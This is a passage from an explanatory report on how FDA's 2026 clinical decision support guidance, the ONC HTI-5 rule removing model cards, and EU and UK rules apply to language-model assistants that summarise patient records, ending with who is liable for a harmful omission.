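- show the relevant facts about the patient alongside the recommendation, including any data that are missing or corrupted

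Vendors may use other methods if clinicians can still review the basis for the software's recommendations. The FDA also wants vendors to put the information that matters most for the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader.

In one of the FDA's examples, the software fails only the fourth test. It reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its users have enough time and training to assess the evidence. It is still a device because it doesn't adequately disclose what it took from the record, which variables influenced its recommendations, or what data the developer used to train and validate it. A record assistant that recommended treatment without citing the chart would probably fail for the same reasons.

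In an example that passes, software lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient meets the criteria in the guidelines, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record.

The test concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, whether or not they do it. The physicians in Verma's study often relied on a summary alone, but that would not by itself make the summariser a device.

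### What changed from 2022

In 2022 the FDA expected software to offer more than one option. The FDA now accepts a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

FDA writes in its guidance that it will exercise enforcement discretion for such software, which means that it does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the American law firm Cooley, goes further than the guidance by saying that such software can now count as "non-device". FDA could end its enforcement discretion by revising the guidance, but only Congress can change the statutory exemption for non-device software.

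The FDA also became more lenient about some risk scores. Software may estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular events from factors such as blood pressure and smoking, but predicting that risk for the next 24 hours still makes it a device.

The text of the 2026 guidance confirms the law firm Cooley's report that FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth test, although law firms disagree about whether FDA moved or removed it. Under that test, FDA defines the bias much as earlier research does and notes that it gets worse when people have to act quickly.

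FDA applies the same reasoning to software for critical, time-sensitive tasks. It does not consider such software to pass the fourth test, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations, so the software remains a device. FDA's summary of the third test no longer mentions urgency, and the correction of 29 January deleted a leftover reference to it. Many of the examples still cite both the third and fourth tests, however, so the change probably makes little practical difference.

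Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their careers, and that FDA cites only one article to support its concern, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. That article is weak evidence, but newer medical evidence, including the first Lahore trial, supports the concern. Physicians in that trial followed wrong advice even though their decisions were not urgent, which suggests that FDA may overestimate how well clinicians catch errors when they have time.

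### Applying the tests to three answers

None of FDA's examples describes a language model answering questions about a chart, so the classifications below are interpretations.

| Output | Likely status | What could make it a device |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a chart | Not a device | It interprets scans or hourly readings, or gives advice without showing its basis |
| Answer to "any recent chemotherapy?" | Not a device | The vendor intends it for urgent decisions |
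| Recommendation of a drug | Depends on the wording and evidence | It directs treatment, or the clinician can't review its basis |

Chart summaries have the easiest case for passing the third test, because FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that pass it. But its examples are simple, such as software that gathers possible care instructions for discharge papers, and none involves selecting a few facts from years of notes. The fourth test is also hard to apply to summaries, because it concerns the basis of a recommendation and a summary can affect care without recommending anything.

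The chemotherapy question is typical of those in Stanford's logs. A doctor can check the answer "Yes, doxorubicin in April" in seconds if it links to the infusion record. But a "No" is based on a search that found nothing, so the doctor would need to know which dates and sources the search covered.

Urgency can change too, even when the question and answer stay the same. An oncologist planning next month's treatment has time to check the answer, but an emergency doctor may not if the patient has a fever soon after chemotherapy, which can mean an infection that needs antibiotics within an hour. FDA's test depends on the software's intended use. A vendor can describe an open-ended assistant as a tool for reviewing charts, but emergency doctors could still use it for urgent decisions.

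The wording of a drug recommendation can affect whether FDA treats it as a device function. A warning that a drug conflicts with a patient's disease is not a device function under FDA's approach if the software also passes the fourth test. The NHS model's warning that verapamil can worsen heart failure would fit this description. Its advice to stop the drug immediately looks more like a directive, which fails the third test.

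The clinician who reviewed the case wanted a specialist to discuss safer alternatives before the patient stopped verapamil, though the vendor could argue that stopping it was the only appropriate option. FDA's leniency for single recommendations therefore depends on whether only one option is appropriate, which the model may misjudge.

### When the software also chooses the evidence

Older decision support software usually has fixed inputs. A stroke risk calculator, for example, needs the patient's age, sex and a short list of diagnoses. If the screen shows "diabetes: no", a doctor who knows the patient has diabetes can correct it. A record assistant makes a new selection of inputs for each question, so the doctor has no fixed list to check them against.

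An assistant might recommend apixaban for a 74-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and accurately cite his diagnosis, his kidney function and a current guideline, but fail to retrieve a letter from another hospital about a bleed in his brain last year. The doctor could review everything on the screen and reasonably agree without learning about the bleed, which might have changed the recommendation.

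The FDA partly anticipates this problem. It expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information" and wants software to disclose missing data. But software can report that an item is missing only if it checks for it. The software for kidney failure has a list of expected inputs, while an open-ended assistant generally doesn't.

A clinician can judge whether the displayed evidence supports the recommendation, but can't tell from the display whether that evidence is complete. A vendor might answer that the clinician can open the chart. That may satisfy the wording of the law, but it fits poorly with the FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions, where the chart is also available and the problem is a lack of time.

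For a narrow task, vendors could solve much of the problem by deciding in advance what information the software must look for. Before recommending an anticoagulant, the software could look for past bleeding, kidney function, weight and other medicines, and mark each as found, not found or not searched. An entry such as "Past bleeding: none found in this hospital's notes since 2024; outside records not searched" would show the doctor where to look.

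### The disclosure rule that ends on 28 December

A separate federal rule, known as HTI-1, has required vendors to disclose information about predictive tools in record software, whether or not the tools are medical devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) used the rule to add requirements for "decision support interventions" to its voluntary certification programme for record software. Hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes.

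HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines a predictive tool as technology that supports decisions using relationships derived from training or example data. Language models learn this way, so a vendor's record assistant could qualify if clinicians use its output to make decisions. The rule applied to developers of certified record software and probably had little effect on assistants that hospitals built themselves, such as ChatEHR and Scout.

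Since January 2025, these developers have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the change that followed. The attributes include a tool's developer and funders, training data, performance and known risks. People often call this information a model card. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

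In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps the other 39, including basic privacy and security requirements, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. But it still removes the model cards and the risk-management duty completely.

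ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Until then, developers must still provide model cards.

Some vendors will have a reason to keep the source attributes. FDA's third recommendation for the fourth test covers much the same ground, so a vendor that wants to stay outside device regulation should still be able to explain how it developed and validated its tool. But the vendor makes the first judgement about whether its product passes, and FDA doesn't review software before sale if it isn't a device.

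Model cards also have a limit that neither rule addresses. They describe a tool in general, so even a thorough card would not show that a particular summary had left out a patient's apixaban. It could, however, help a hospital find out before buying the tool whether the developer had ever measured omissions.

In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it intends to prioritize FHIR interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions". It also expects newer standards such as MCP, which the Tokyo team used, to work alongside FHIR. These plans could create new risks, because assistants that write to the record would lack the protection that read-only access gives ChatGPT's connection to Epic.

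### The arguments over lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules can point to patients who benefit from the tools. Stanford's SCM Navigator found many eligible surgical patients whom physicians had missed, and if a tool like that is delayed, physicians could continue to miss such patients. Models also improve quickly. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in Chen's medication test, and a lengthy review of each new version could leave hospitals using worse ones.

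A related argument is that the clinician is trained, knows the patient and remains responsible for the decision. Regulating every tool that informs such decisions would cover much ordinary software. Pennic reports that the federal government also estimates HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record software vendors, welcomed several of the changes while it was still evaluating the rule.

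ONC argued against model cards partly on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened them during care. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but argues that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety. A large majority of public comments opposed the proposal to remove the cards. Hospitals can now demand the same information in their contracts, but a small hospital may have little power to insist on it.

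The critics have the better argument here, because a developer can document its tool once for all its customers, which should cost less than having each hospital ask separately. The case for lighter rules is stronger as an objection to lengthy reviews before sale.

ONC also reasoned that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. But many decision support tools fall outside FDA's review because they pass the four tests. According to the essay, the rule against discrimination is then the only federal minimum for these tools, and a summariser that omits blood thinners equally often for all patients would not obviously break it.

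Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record how often staff overturn a tool's output. Its example comes from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84 per cent. Reviewers approved about 58 per cent of the requests that the AI had not ((84 − 62) / 38). Payment decisions are very different from questions about a chart, but a similar log of corrected summaries would give hospitals some of the evidence they lack.

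FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI that does count as a device. On 18 August FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments. The law firm Katten explains that the paper would rank such devices by clinical significance and autonomy. A tool that can place an order itself has more autonomy than one that lists options for a doctor. Before sale, developers would test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use, an approach loosely based on how physicians train. After sale, they might have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product.

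The trade publication MedTech Dive notes that the paper is not new policy or guidance. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the FDA has not specified how closely it would scrutinize each combination of significance and autonomy, or how the two scales relate to the three existing risk classes for devices.

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that poorly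 judged rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It also wants FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. A chart summariser that passes the four tests would then stay outside the new framework, even if it often omitted important information.

### Voluntary standards, Europe and the United Kingdom

Hospitals can fill some of the gap. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, issued voluntary joint guidance on using AI responsibly. They ask hospitals to monitor their tools after installation and to report safety problems confidentially. CHAI also has a voluntary framework for testing tools that retrieve information from patient records. Hospitals can also set their own rules, as Duke did with its staged approval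 of saved prompts.

European law has no equivalent of the fourth test. Under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it. EU guidance excludes software that only stores records or performs a simple search, but not software that interprets records to identify medical findings. A record assistant that answers "any recent chemotherapy?" from free-text notes could therefore count as a device in Europe but not in the United States, depending on its stated purpose.

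The United Kingdom takes a similar view of summaries. In April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England says that software that summarises using generative AI is probably a medical device, while software that only transcribes probably isn't. NHS safety standards require both the supplier and the organisation using the software to assess its hazards. Many British software devices are still in the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance, so a summariser may not have been independently tested even if it is classed as a device.

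### Who is liable for a wrong summary

It is unclear whether any court has ruled on harm caused by a language model's summary of a patient's record. Without a known ruling, the best guide to liability in the United States is ordinary negligence law, which varies by state. A product's exemption from device regulation does not determine who is liable if the product causes harm.

Suppose an assistant answers "No" when a doctor asks whether a patient takes a blood thinner. The doctor performs a lumbar puncture, and the patient bleeds and loses the use of her legs. She could bring claims against three parties:

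| Party | Main question for the court |
|---|---|
| Doctor | Would a reasonably careful doctor have checked the medication list or asked the patient first? |
| Hospital | Is it responsible for the doctor's mistake, or was it careless in choosing, configuring or monitoring the assistant? |
| Vendor | Was the product defective, or did the vendor fail to warn of a risk it knew about? |

The doctor is the easiest to blame, because checking for anticoagulants before this procedure is standard practice. The hospital's position would be weaker if it had limited the search to twelve months without telling its staff. A claim against the vendor may be the hardest to win, partly because American courts have not always treated software as a product, and partly because the vendor can point to its instructions to check the source record. The contract between the vendor and the hospital may also decide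 which of them ultimately pays.

The provider groups' request to FDA would not change this directly. FDA can require developers to test and monitor devices, but state law largely determines who compensates an injured patient. In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It should make claims against vendors easier, since the patient must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless.

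In either system, the patient would need evidence of what the assistant displayed. If the software doesn't save its summaries, as in the UCLA trial, the chart may show that she was taking apixaban but not that the summary the doctor saw left it out. The omission would then look like the doctor's mistake.
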